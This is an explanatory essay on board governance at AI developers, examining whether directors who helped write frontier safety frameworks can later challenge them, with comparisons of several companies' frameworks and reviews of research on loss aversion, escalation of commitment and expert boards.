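# Board independence and directors' capacity to challenge safety frameworks at AI developers

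## What is a safety framework, and who can change it?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which model abilities would be dangerous, how its staff will test for them, and what the company must do before it continues training or releases a model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework a responsible scaling policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a preparedness framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a frontier safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the first such policy appeared in September of that year. More followed after May 2024, when sixteen companies made voluntary, government-backed safety commitments. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) grew out of those commitments.

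Lawmakers have since built on these frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two sets of rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what will count as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. The code, as quoted in METR's (2025) example framework for such companies, requires this document to be "state-of-the-art", which means going beyond best practice. A developer therefore writes much of the standard that a regulator will hold it to and can rewrite it later, so it matters who inside the company gets to write and change it.

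Some directors helped create the safety frameworks they are supposed to oversee. Suppose that in 2024 a director sat on the working group that set her company's threshold for biological weapons. She recommended that a model should count as dangerous once it could give real help to someone with little training and modest funds, and the board adopted her wording. Two years later, a scientist on the testing staff tells the board that the threshold is too lax. He says that models below it already save trained biologists weeks of work, and that the company has no duty to add safeguards for those models. The other directors ask her whether he is right, since she knows the subject best.

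Suppose a director who helped set a safety threshold is later told that it should be stricter. If she agrees, a release is delayed and she admits that she set the threshold in the wrong place. If she disagrees, nobody else in the room can easily tell whether she is defending the threshold on its merits or because it is hers, and she may not be able to tell either. But she remembers what evidence the group had, which stricter wording it rejected and why, all of which would take a newcomer months to learn. The dispute over directors and safety frameworks is largely about whether that knowledge outweighs the problems created by her stake in the answer.

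### The parts of a framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, is a good example because it is only twenty pages long and has all the usual parts.

Google's framework starts from thresholds. The main ones are critical capability levels, each defined as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. They cover weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research itself. A model reaches the weapons level if, compared with a world without generative AI, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The April 2026 version adds a lower tier, the tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". In a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff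 member of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, points out that the two weapons levels differ only in those adjectives, and that Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins. A director who wanted to know whether the weapons threshold was too lax would first have to ask management what it means by "severe".

Staff then use tests, called evaluations, to judge how near a model is to a threshold. Google runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. It repeats this for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for calling the risk acceptable. Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, to catch a model that might reach that level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff analyse the risk and draw up a response plan.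 The plan usually involves safeguards, but if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold instead.

The two kinds of safeguards are security measures and deployment measures. Security measures stop outsiders and insiders from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Google grades these measures on a scale from RAND, a research institute, and recommends a slightly strengthened level 2 for the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could fully automate any Google team's work on AI capabilities. Deployment measures limit what a released model will do, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or by monitoring its use. For a model at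 a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google leaves itself a good deal of room in that argument, because it may count a release as adding little risk if another company has already released a similar model with weaker protections.

The text gives less detail about decision rights. Google states that a release goes ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but does not say which function that is. The GovAI reviewer calls the new governance section thin and notes that it does not specify who is responsible for which decisions, how staff escalate a concern, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

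The last part of a safety framework covers how it can be amended. Google promises to review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been materially undermined. Staff assess whether the framework is still fit for purpose and whether the company has followed it. They may then change the thresholds, tests or safeguards, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. This does not necessarily mean that those bodies can reject it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, with a new one about every eight months after the first. A director who helped set a threshold in the first version would therefore have had three chances to reopen it.

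### What directors do

A company's shareholders normally elect its board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and is legally responsible for how the company is governed. Executives work full time running the company. A few of them may also sit on the board, but most directors of a large company are outsiders who meet several times a year and read what management sends them in between. A full board cannot examine every subject in depth, so it delegates some, such as audit, executive pay and sometimes risk or safety, to committees of three or four members. A director counts as independent if they pass a legal or stock-exchange test of having no disqualifying tie to the company or its managers.

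Scholars of corporate governance usually assign directors two jobs, monitoring and advising. Directors monitor by checking on management for the people the company answers to, and stepping in when management fails them. They advise by using their experience to help management make better decisions. For a safety framework, monitoring means asking whether staff ran the tests before the release, whether the safeguards were working at the time, and who signed off. Advising means telling management that the weapons threshold looks too high, or that the company should hire a virologist before setting one.

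The same director both advises on a policy and monitors it, often in the same meeting and from the same papers. Giving good advice draws the director into making a policy that they must later judge. But a director who stays out of that process, and so has no feel for how the tests work, can ask little more than whether management followed the procedure. To challenge a policy usefully, directors need some understanding of the technology, some distance from the people who built the policy, and enough authority for their objections to change what happens, but a board can easily have any one of these without the others.

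### Four ways to be involved

A director's "involvement" in a safety framework can mean at least four activities, which leave the director in different positions. People who worry about directors assessing their own work tend to treat these activities as one.

The director in the example was designing the framework when she helped choose its threshold. Other people know about her role, so her reputation is tied to the framework's specific wording.

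When directors approve a safety framework, they vote on a text that management drafted. A director who approves it takes formal responsibility for the whole document, but she may have had a week to read forty pages and may have no strong view about any line. She can later say truthfully that she relied on the experts. That makes it easier for her to change her mind, but it also raises some doubt about how closely she examined the framework.

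Applying a framework means making or reviewing a decision about one model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes one such decision. Meta's staff rated the model "high risk" under the company's framework before safeguards. They then added several layers of protection, judged that the remaining risk in every domain had fallen to "moderate or lower", and released the model in July 2026. A director reviewing such a release would want to know how staff established that the protections lowered the risk by a whole category, and how much time the testers had. She would have little reason to dispute the threshold for "high". Her judgement would depend on the evidence, and new evidence could overturn it without anyone changing the framework.

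Reviewing after a failure is the hardest of the four tasks for someone who has done any of the others. When a model causes harm or staff breach the framework, the reviewer has to decide whether people broke a sound rule or followed a bad one. A director who designed the rule has a reason to blame the people, while one who cleared the release has a reason to blame the rule. These biases may be unconscious, and they may not decide the outcome. The board still needs to know what a director did, not only whether she was involved, because her role affects which way she is likely to err.

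The opening case is a kind of fifth situation, because nothing has gone wrong yet. A member of staff has an argument, but no accident forces the board to consider it, so the board can drop the subject without immediate consequences.

### Who holds these powers at each developer

The table shows who does what under the current frameworks of four developers. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it covers only the board's role. Entries marked "2025 edition" come from the first edition of Microsoft's framework, published in February 2025.

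| Developer and version | Drafts | Approves a release | Amends | Hears of breaches | Board's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Nobody named | An unnamed "governance function" | Unnamed staff, at least yearly; unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review | The same unnamed bodies, through the yearly assessment of adherence | No committee named |
| Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, April 2026 | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Director of Alignment and Risk | Both of these executives and an internal governance function | Oversees "product and regulatory compliance"; no committee named |
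| Microsoft, February 2026 | Microsoft, with advice from internal and external experts | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates (2025 edition) | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes (2025 edition) | Internal channels for staff concerns (2025 edition) | A committee of independent directors covers responsible AI |
| xAI (2026), June 2026 | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Unnamed "risk owners"; authorities where the law requires it | No mention of a board |
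| OpenAI | | | | | The Safety and Security Committee can delay or stop a release |
| Anthropic | | | | | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect most directors |

Of the four, Meta is the most open about which offices hold responsibility. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the current framework in April as a more rigorous replacement for an earlier one. Under it, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model its risk level. According to one passage, either of them may then clear the model for release, but another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director is also responsible for updating the framework. Employee reports that the company has breached the framework ultimately go to these same two people, along with an internal governance function that reviews risk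 management across the company. So the problem in the opening example exists at Meta among executives, one level below the board, because they set the rule, apply it, revise it and hear the complaints about it.

This arrangement makes the board's role more important, because someone outside that group has to be able to ask whether the rule is any good. Meta describes the board's role in one sentence, which says that directors oversee "the company's product and regulatory compliance". Read narrowly, that covers whether staff followed the framework but not whether its thresholds are right. California's law may broaden the role slightly, since breaching a published framework can now break the law and so become a compliance matter. That would still give directors a reason to enforce the framework but no particular reason to question it.

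Google names fewer people. The nearest thing to a public list of those behind its framework is the signatures on *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the blog post that announced version 3.0. The "corporate governance bodies" that review updates could include Alphabet's board, one of its committees, or a group of executives. A director could well have a strong role that Google has chosen not to describe, but outsiders can't tell from the framework, and neither can an employee who wants to know where to take an objection.

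xAI offers least. It devotes two sentences to governance, to the effect that it has internal structures and practices which meet the law and make sure that staff carry out the framework. It promises to release a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and a reader never learns who does the determining. The company that issued the document is xAI LLC, a limited liability company, and American law does not oblige companies of that type to have a board of directors at all.

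At three of these companies, founders have enough control to replace a director who objects, almost at will. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together hold a majority of the votes at its parent, Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta through the same kind of shares, and Elon Musk controls xAI through its parent, SpaceX. Directors can still raise challenges, since a founder may want critics on the board and may listen to them. But a director who objects has to rely on persuasion, because outside shareholders can't outvote the founders.

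Microsoft has no such shareholder, and its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee has AI in its remit. As Microsoft quotes the charter, the committee helps the board to oversee policies and risks concerning "responsible artificial intelligence". The same sentence of the charter also lists environmental sustainability, privacy, digital safety, antitrust, trade and national security, so the committee has to divide its time between frontier models and many other subjects. All members of the board's four standing committees are independent, which Microsoft's *Board Committees* page explains as having no relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. Microsoft also states in writing that internal experts who are independent of the team developing a model decide whether to bring in qualified outsiders to test it. This separation within management would help any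 director who wanted a second opinion. Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

A director asked to judge OpenAI's safety framework would have to ask which document that means, because the company has two. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, with internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. According to the GovAI reviewer, Anthropic has split its documents in a similar way. A company with two documents might loosen the internal one while leaving the one that regulators read unchanged, and this possibility is worth a director's attention even if neither company intends it.

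### What the 2025 ratings measured

Only one large study has scored the governance parts of safety frameworks line by line. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, drew 65 weighted criteria from practices in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other hazardous industries. They scored twelve developers' frameworks on each criterion, giving a written reason for each of the 780 scores and a supporting quotation where there was one.

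The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had written down on each criterion. They suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field, which seems fair for some parts of a framework. For example, nobody has a settled method for estimating the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon.

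That excuse is weaker for governance, one of the four areas scored. The researchers divided it into decision-making, advisory and challenge functions, audit, board-level oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that copied the best of its peers would have scored 75%, the widest such gap in the study. One explanation the researchers offer is that governance can borrow from long precedent in other industries, while AI risk analysis is still being developed. If so, most developers could have written much more about who makes decisions and who checks them without any new science.

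The median developer scored 0% on the criterion for an executive risk officer, a senior manager whose job is to oversee risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning something close. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit, the staff who check a company's own procedures and in many industries report to a board committee. A director without either has to learn about the framework from the executives who run it. The researchers also found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Some developers had weakened their commitments in later versions without giving a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they were correcting a real mistake or backing away from a commitment.

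The researchers acknowledge that their method has limits. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do, and the scoring involved judgement. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality. Google's latest revision, in April 2026, added a governance section where earlier versions had none. A score based only on whether governance is described might reward this section, although it names no office, committee or person. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all published new versions since the study, so its scores for them apply to older texts.

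For the director in the opening example, the bigger limit is that a rating can't establish whether anyone on the committee has ever objected to a threshold, or what became of the objection. It can establish that a company has promised a board committee, and whether it has written down what the committee may stop. This is useful because a director with no stated power to refuse starts from a weak position. But a company whose directors approve everything could earn full marks, while one where a single stubborn director holds up releases scores nothing. Finding out how directors use their power would require minutes, records of votes, evidence of releases delayed after a board meeting, and accounts from people who were in the room.

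## Why might directors go easy on a framework they helped to design?

AI developers rarely publish board minutes, so the argument that directors go easy on their own frameworks rests mostly on theories and studies from other settings. Auditors have acted on a simple version of this argument for decades. An accountant who prepared a set of figures may not assess them properly when she later audits them, a danger that auditors call a self-review threat. The profession's international code of ethics lists this threat separately from self-interest. The distinction makes sense because an accountant could have nothing to gain from the figures and still fail to see what is wrong with them. The rules apply even without proof of bias. In the United States, for example, an accounting firm may not keep the books of a listed company that it audits.

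No general rule stops directors from judging a policy they helped to write. Companies would struggle to work under one, because boards routinely approve strategies and then oversee them. How worrying this is depends on why authors lose objectivity and how much they lose. Behavioural-agency theory offers one explanation for the loss, but there is much less evidence about how large it is.

### From agency theory to behavioural-agency theory

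Agency theory treats a company's shareholders as principals, who own it, and its executives as agents, who run it on the shareholders' behalf. The executives know more than the shareholders and may want different things, so the shareholders need someone to watch them, or a pay scheme under which both gain together. Pepper (2019), in *Agency Theory and Executive Pay*, describes the standard version, in which executives are rational, self-interested and motivated only by money. Agency theorists therefore want directors to supervise management's decisions and not to make them. But if money is the only motive, a director who owns no shares and has no tie to management has little reason to protect a bad safety threshold, even one she wrote.

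Wiseman and Gomez-Mejia (1998), in *A behavioral agency model of managerial risk taking*, kept the conflict of interest and the need for monitoring. They replaced the assumptions about risk with ones from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under uncertainty. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they have now, and they give a loss more weight than an equal gain. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people value a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. The 2.25 measures loss aversion, and the exponent means that each further unit matters slightly less than the one before. These are medians from 25 graduate students choosing between gambles for money, so they are at best a rough guide to how a director weighs a change of policy.

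In the resulting model, an agent bears risk only when something she already counts as hers is under threat. People can start counting a gain as theirs almost at once. In *Disentangling Compensation and Employment Risks Using the Behavioral Agency Model*, Larraza-Kintana, Wiseman and colleagues (2007) tested this on 108 chief executives whose companies had gone public between 1993 and 1995. Executives whose unexercised stock options had gained more value took fewer risks, as the theory predicts for people protecting a paper gain. Those in more danger of losing their jobs took more risks. Only about 9% of the chief executives approached replied, although the researchers found no significant differences between the companies that took part and the rest.

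A director who helped to write a safety framework would want to protect her reputation for having got it right. If that reputation is secure, she may avoid any change that puts it in question, though she might gamble on one if she expects to lose her seat anyway. A choice that feels cautious to her, such as leaving a lax threshold alone, can still increase the risk to everyone else.

Pepper and Gore (2015), in *Behavioral agency theory*, adopted these assumptions about risk and added others about how executives discount the future, how much they care about fair treatment, and how they trade extrinsic motivation (from pay and other rewards) against intrinsic motivation (from the work itself). Pepper's 2019 book reports some of the evidence. When he and Gore offered executives a choice between a guaranteed $41,250 and a 50% chance of $90,000, 63% took the guaranteed sum, although the gamble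 was worth $45,000 on average. The median executive discounted future pay by 33% a year, when the risk-free rate was about 1%. On average, executives would have given up about 28% of their income for a more ideal job. That last figure probably matters most here, because people who agree to oversee AI safety presumably do it at least partly out of conviction.

Pepper and Gore treat motivation as mostly good for shareholders, since an agent who wants to do the work well is likely to serve them well. But Khanin, Turel and colleagues (2021), in *The possible pitfalls of boards' engagement in the strategic management process*, argue that too much extrinsic motivation can tempt executives into fraud. Too much intrinsic motivation, they suggest, can make directors emotionally attached to practices they helped to develop and unwilling to criticise them. The usual tests of independence would miss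 this attachment because they cover only financial, professional and family ties. A director could pass all of them and still be attached to a threshold in the framework because she spent her evenings working on it for a year.

Applying behavioural-agency theory to directors stretches it beyond its original subject. Pepper (2015), in *Intrinsic Motivation and the Crowding-Out Conjecture*, describes the theory as first and foremost about executive pay and "not a complete theory of executive agency". Foss (2012), in *Behavioral Agency Theory*, took a wider view, placing Pepper and Gore's article among attempts to bring behavioural ideas into agency theory as a whole. Even on that view, directors fit awkwardly, because they are agents of the shareholders but also monitor the other agents, and most of them work part time. The general findings on loss aversion may well apply to them, but we can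 learn little about a safety committee from the findings on bonuses and stock options.

### From authorship to silence

Before the board votes on the biological weapons threshold that the director helped to set, it can compare strict and lax wording on equal terms. Once it adopts her wording, that wording is likely to become the reference point for later discussion, and anyone who wants a stricter threshold has to argue for changing it. The extra safety then looks like a gain, while the delayed release and the admission of a mistake look like losses.

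The director may also value the threshold more because she thinks of it as hers. Psychologists call this the endowment effect, and have mostly studied it with objects that people own. Khanin and colleagues apply it to strategies, arguing that directors who are heavily involved in forming a strategy come to see it as their own. The effect ought to be stronger for a director who designed a threshold than for one who only voted for a framework that others wrote. It may be weak even for a designer if ten people argued over the wording and nobody got what they wanted.

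Then the scientist reports that models below the threshold already help trained biologists. The director asks how many biologists took part, and whether they could have found the same material with a search engine. A neutral reviewer would ask the same questions. But if an earlier test with just as few people had suggested that the threshold was fine, and she hadn't asked how many took part in that one, it would suggest confirmation bias, which means giving more weight to evidence that supports one's view.

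The director's expertise could also keep her from seeing problems with the framework. Erik Dane, a management scholar, argued in 2010 that people who become expert in a field settle into a stable way of seeing its problems and lose some flexibility, which he called cognitive entrenchment. The director's working group defined danger as help for people with little training. After two years of thinking in those terms, she may consider a finding about trained biologists interesting but irrelevant. She would then leave the threshold unchallenged because she hadn't recognised the finding as an objection, not because she wanted to defend the threshold. Colleagues would find this harder to spot than vanity. Dane also argued, though, that experts who work in fast-changing conditions should become less entrenched, and AI is changing very fast.

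A director who helped design a framework can defeat a scientist's objection to one of its thresholds without arguing against it. If she says the threshold is fine, the other directors will probably defer to her and move on to the next item. Her attachment to the framework can then decide the matter for the whole board, even if the others have no stake in the wording. Social and career pressures can also keep directors who had no part in the design from objecting.

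### An illustration with numbers

The following numbers are invented to show how loss aversion could change a decision. Suppose that a proposed revision would bring 10 units of safety and cost the framework's author 6 units of credibility. A neutral reviewer counts both at face value, gets 10 − 6 = +4, and supports the revision. If the author weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, she gets 10 − (2.25 × 6) = 10 − 13.5 = −3.5, and rejects it. (Including the exponent of 0.88 would give about −3.3, so it makes little difference here.)

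Loss aversion leads the author to reject a revision that she would have supported if somebody else had written the framework, even though she cares about safety as much as the reviewer does. Both would accept any revision worth more than 13.5 units of safety and reject any worth less than 6, so they disagree only about revisions between those values. If the theory is right, we should expect authors to accept changes that are obviously and urgently needed, but to resist the moderate improvements that make up much of the ordinary maintenance of a framework.

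The table shows other possible causes of the same rejection. In the third row, the director applies the 33% discount rate from Pepper's executives to a safety benefit that arrives after three years, while the embarrassment is immediate. In the fourth row, the director cares only half as much about a benefit that goes to other people.

| Who is judging the revision | Safety | Credibility | Result |
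|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reviewer | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| Author who weighs losses 2.25 times | +10 | −13.5 | −3.5 |
| Author without loss aversion who discounts a benefit three years away | +4.25 | −6 | −1.75 |
| Author without loss aversion who gives half weight to benefits for others | +5 | −6 | −1 |
| Loss-averse author who sees the lax threshold as a loss of safety | +22.5 | −13.5 | +9 |

No one could therefore tell from her vote whether she was loss-averse, impatient or merely selfish. Ordinary agency theory can explain the fourth row without psychology.

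The last row is the most awkward for the theory. In it, the director's reference point is the protection that the company promised the public, not the text that the board adopted. The scientist's finding then means that the public has already lost 10 units of that protection, and loss aversion makes the director keener to restore them. Calculation can't settle which reference point she uses, because that depends on her psychology. It may depend on something as simple as whether the scientist opens with "we should tighten the threshold" or "the threshold is not giving us the protection we announced".

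### What a survey of Canadian directors found

Khanin and colleagues have the most direct evidence that involvement changes how directors see their company. They surveyed people at the end of a training course for directors in Canada, and 367 of the 410 on the course responded. The respondents had served on boards for one to 26 years, and those who sat on several boards answered for the one they knew best. About 41% of the organisations were non-profits, 17% were state-owned, 17% were private companies and 12% were public companies. The rest included hospitals, credit unions and industry associations.

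To measure participation in forming strategy, the researchers asked whether the board formally reviewed the organisation's mission, vision, values, objectives and choice of major businesses. They then asked whether the board formally approved each of the five, and counted the yes answers. For monitoring, they asked how much information of five kinds the board received, including management's planning assumptions and the alternatives it had rejected. Directors rated their own and their board's satisfaction on scales from 1 to 10.

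The researchers then used structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked relationships at once. The path coefficients in the table show how many standard deviations one measure rises when another rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors are held constant.

| Predictor | What it predicts | Path coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | Satisfaction with performance | 0.20 |
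| Participation in forming strategy | Satisfaction with performance | 0.35 |
| Participation in forming strategy | Satisfaction with planning | 0.42 |
| Monitoring of how strategy is carried out | Satisfaction with planning | 0.26 |
| Satisfaction with performance | Satisfaction with strategy | 0.22 |
| Satisfaction with planning | Satisfaction with strategy | 0.61 |

All six coefficients were statistically significant. Return on equity and participation together explained 16% of the variation in satisfaction with performance. Participation and monitoring explained 35% of the variation in satisfaction with planning, and the two kinds of satisfaction explained 56% of the variation in satisfaction with strategy. Khanin and colleagues stress that participation predicted satisfaction with performance more strongly than the organisation's financial return did, and this difference was significant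 in a separate test. A coefficient of 0.35 corresponds to roughly half a point on the ten-point scale.

Khanin and colleagues warn that if directors who helped to form a strategy stay satisfied while results get worse, they will be slow to change it. The published model does not test this, because it does not check whether poor returns lowered satisfaction less among directors who had participated more. It shows only that good returns and participation are each associated with higher satisfaction.

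The data also come from one questionnaire given on a single day, so causation could run the other way. Managers of a well-run organisation may be more willing to involve the board, and its directors would be more satisfied because the organisation is well run. Some people also give high marks to everything, which would raise all the satisfaction scores together.

The measures raise doubts about both headline coefficients. One of the two questions behind "satisfaction with planning" asked how satisfied the board was with its own level of involvement in planning. Boards that participate more will tend to be happier with their involvement, which probably inflates the 0.42. The larger coefficient for participation also depends on the model, since in the simple correlations monitoring predicted satisfaction with planning slightly better than participation did (0.45 against 0.41). Return on equity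 is a poor measure of how well a charity or a hospital is doing, and four in ten organisations in the sample were non-profits. It would have been surprising if return on equity had predicted satisfaction well, so the comparison of 0.35 with 0.20 is less striking than it looks.

Khanin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure any of the biases in their theory, and they advise readers to treat their statements about its pitfalls with caution. They also did not ask whether respondents were independent directors. Moreover, a satisfied director can still be critical. She can think her company's strategy is good and still vote against part of it, or she may be satisfied because management changed the strategy after she objected.

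The survey is weak evidence about safety frameworks because it mostly covers formal review and approval of a list of objectives, which is much closer to voting on a framework than to designing a threshold. It makes it plausible that directors think better of a framework after helping to approve it, but it cannot show whether they would then dismiss a scientist who found a fault in it.

### Escalation of commitment

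Experiments can deal with the problem of cause and effect because the researcher decides who is responsible for what. In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice-president. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. The other half read that a different officer had already made the choice. Staw then told some students in each half that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked all of them to divide a further $20 million between the two divisions.

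Students who had picked the division themselves, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Researchers have since called this tendency to put more money into a failing choice when one is responsible for it "escalation of commitment."

Bad news seems to have had an effect beyond the students' existing preferences, which fits Staw's view that people wanted to justify their earlier decision. The students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one and might have gone on thinking so after one bad result, whereas the others had never formed a view. But if that were the explanation, the students who chose should also have favoured their division after a success, when they gave it only slightly more than the others did, about $9.2 million against $8.4 million.

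Prospect theory gives another reason why directors might stick with a framework they helped to design. Suppose that a director can admit a mistake now and lose 6 units of credibility for certain, or defend the threshold and face a 50% chance of losing 13. The gamble loses more on average, at 6.5 units. With the exponent of 0.88, however, a certain loss of 6 feels like 4.84 and a 50% chance of losing 13 feels like 4.78. She very slightly prefers to gamble because each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the last. Loss aversion doesn't affect her choice, because it multiplies both sides equally.

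Later studies indicate that the effect Staw found is probably real on average but a good deal less dependable than its fame suggests. In a 2012 meta-analysis of several decades of research, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that people who were responsible for an initial decision did tend to escalate more. But in 1993, Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek reported on three replications of Staw's experiment and four similar tests on marketing decisions. They found little evidence of escalation among their 365 participants.

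The experiment resembles a board's decision in that a responsible person receives bad news about her own choice. But Staw's students were acting a part, and nobody outside the room would learn what they did. A director has a real reputation, which could make the pull to stand by her choice stronger. On the other hand, she has colleagues, time to think, and legal duties to the company. The students also saw clear figures showing that a division had done badly, whereas a safety threshold can be in the wrong place for years before anything visible happens. A director who wants to keep the threshold does not need to put in more money or defend a failure. She can ask for another study, which in many cases would be the right decision.

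This suggests that escalation is a bigger worry in reviews after an incident than in routine revisions. After a model has caused harm, the director who wrote the threshold faces bad results and has a past decision to justify, much as Staw's students did. In a routine revision, the more likely problem is that she sees no bad news to respond to.

### Expert directors and boards under pressure to change

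Evidence about real boards and serious failures comes mainly from banking. In *When experts become liabilities*, Almandoz and Tilcsik (2016) studied "domain experts", directors who had spent most of their careers in the same industry as the company they oversaw. After interviewing directors and chief executives of local US banks, they predicted that a higher share of bankers on a bank's board would make failure more likely when its decisions were especially uncertain. They counted decisions as more uncertain if the bank's assets were growing fast or its markets were hard to predict. According to a summary by IESE (2016), the business school where Almandoz taught, they found in data on more than 1,300 banks over 17 years that banks were more likely to fail if bankers dominated their boards.

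The IESE summary suggests that a bank should probably still have at least a couple of senior bankers on its board, and that the problem starts when they make up too large a share of it. In a blog post about the research, Almandoz contrasts a board on which five of the ten directors are domain experts with one that has two. Several bankers who learned the same methods may find the same risks acceptable, and directors from other fields may be reluctant to question so many of them. If that is what happened, the problem came as much from the mix of people on the board as from any one expert's thinking.

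The condition about uncertainty fits AI developers well, since they grow quickly and have little past experience to draw on. But the study is about expertise rather than authorship, because a banker on a bank's board has not necessarily written any of its lending policies. Bank failure is also an unusually clear outcome, and a badly placed safety threshold may produce nothing comparable. The relationship may not be causal either, as banks that planned to take unusual risks might have recruited more bankers in the first place. The study gives an AI developer a reason to avoid a safety committee whose members all have the same background, but much less reason to exclude a director because she helped with the framework.

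*Boards as a source of inertia* (2019), by Joern Hoppmann, Florian Naegele and Bastien Girod, examines another obstacle, in companies that faced abrupt changes in their surroundings. As Khanin and colleagues describe the study, directors could be driven by self-interest and were reluctant to evaluate and reorganise their own board just when strategy needed to change. New circumstances may call for new people, so apart from any loyalty to a policy, directors have an obvious reason not to conclude that they are the wrong people for the job.

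A safety committee could find itself in this position. Suppose a developer set up its committee when the main worry was harmful text, and its models can now help with laboratory work. The scientist's complaint about the biological threshold then raises the question of why nobody on the committee noticed, and the answer might be that none of them knows enough virology. Directors who would happily change the threshold may be much less willing to give up a seat to someone with that expertise. The companies that Hoppmann and colleagues studied had to respond to change or lose business, so their directors had at least some reason to face the problem. But markets put much less pressure on an AI developer to tighten a safety threshold, so inertia could last longer there.

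No published study appears to have tested any of these ideas on directors of AI developers. In principle, a researcher could do so fairly simply by showing the same proposed revision to directors who had designed a threshold, directors who had only voted for it, and directors who had joined later, then comparing their judgements with those of outside experts. The main difficulty is that the leading developers have perhaps a few dozen outside directors between them, few of whom have designed a threshold. Directors who joined later would also know less about why the threshold is where it is. If they supported the revision more often than the directors who designed the threshold, they could be less attached to the old wording, or they could be unaware of the reasons for it.

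## When does closer involvement make directors better critics?

A director who joins the board after the company has adopted its framework has no wording of her own to defend, but she also has little idea where the framework is weak. Suppose the working group on biological weapons had planned one test with novices and another with trained biologists, but dropped the second because it could not recruit enough biologists in time. The finished framework mentions only the test with novices. Two years later, the scientist reports that models below the threshold save trained biologists weeks of work. This sounds to the newcomer like a new and rather speculative worry. The director who sat on the working group knows that the group took the same worry seriously enough to design a test for it, and that nobody answered the question.

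A closely involved director may prefer to keep quiet about the missing test, for the reasons behavioural-agency theory suggests, but a newcomer can't raise it because she doesn't know about it. The newcomer could ask management for everything relevant, but management would decide what was relevant. Useful questions about a framework tend to be specific, such as why a test covered only novices, and directors learn to ask them partly by being present when staff make those choices.

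### Two arguments for involvement

Pugliese, Bezemer and colleagues (2009), in *Boards of Directors' Contribution to Strategy*, reviewed 150 articles published in 23 management journals between 1972 and 2007. They found that theorists disagree about board involvement largely because they make different assumptions about managers. Agency theorists, who expect managers to serve themselves, often follow Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen's 1983 distinction, in which executives propose and carry out plans (decision management) and directors approve and monitor them (decision control). On this view, a board that helps make strategy becomes jointly responsible for it and loses the distance it needs from managers.

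Stewardship theorists assume that managers want to do the job well and that their interests need not clash with the board's. They conclude that directors should support managers and help them plan. Even well-meaning managers make mistakes, and they have reason to welcome correction from someone who understands the subject. This approach could weaken oversight, since a board that trusts its managers may stop checking them. But if most faults in safety frameworks are honest errors, directors who know too little about the subject may do more damage than directors who lack independence from managers.

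Resource-dependence theorists argue that a company relies on expertise, contacts and other resources that it does not fully control, and that directors can help to supply them. This argument holds whether or not managers are good stewards. A virologist on a safety committee, for example, can tell staff which laboratory skills are hard to acquire, but only if they consult her before they settle the threshold.

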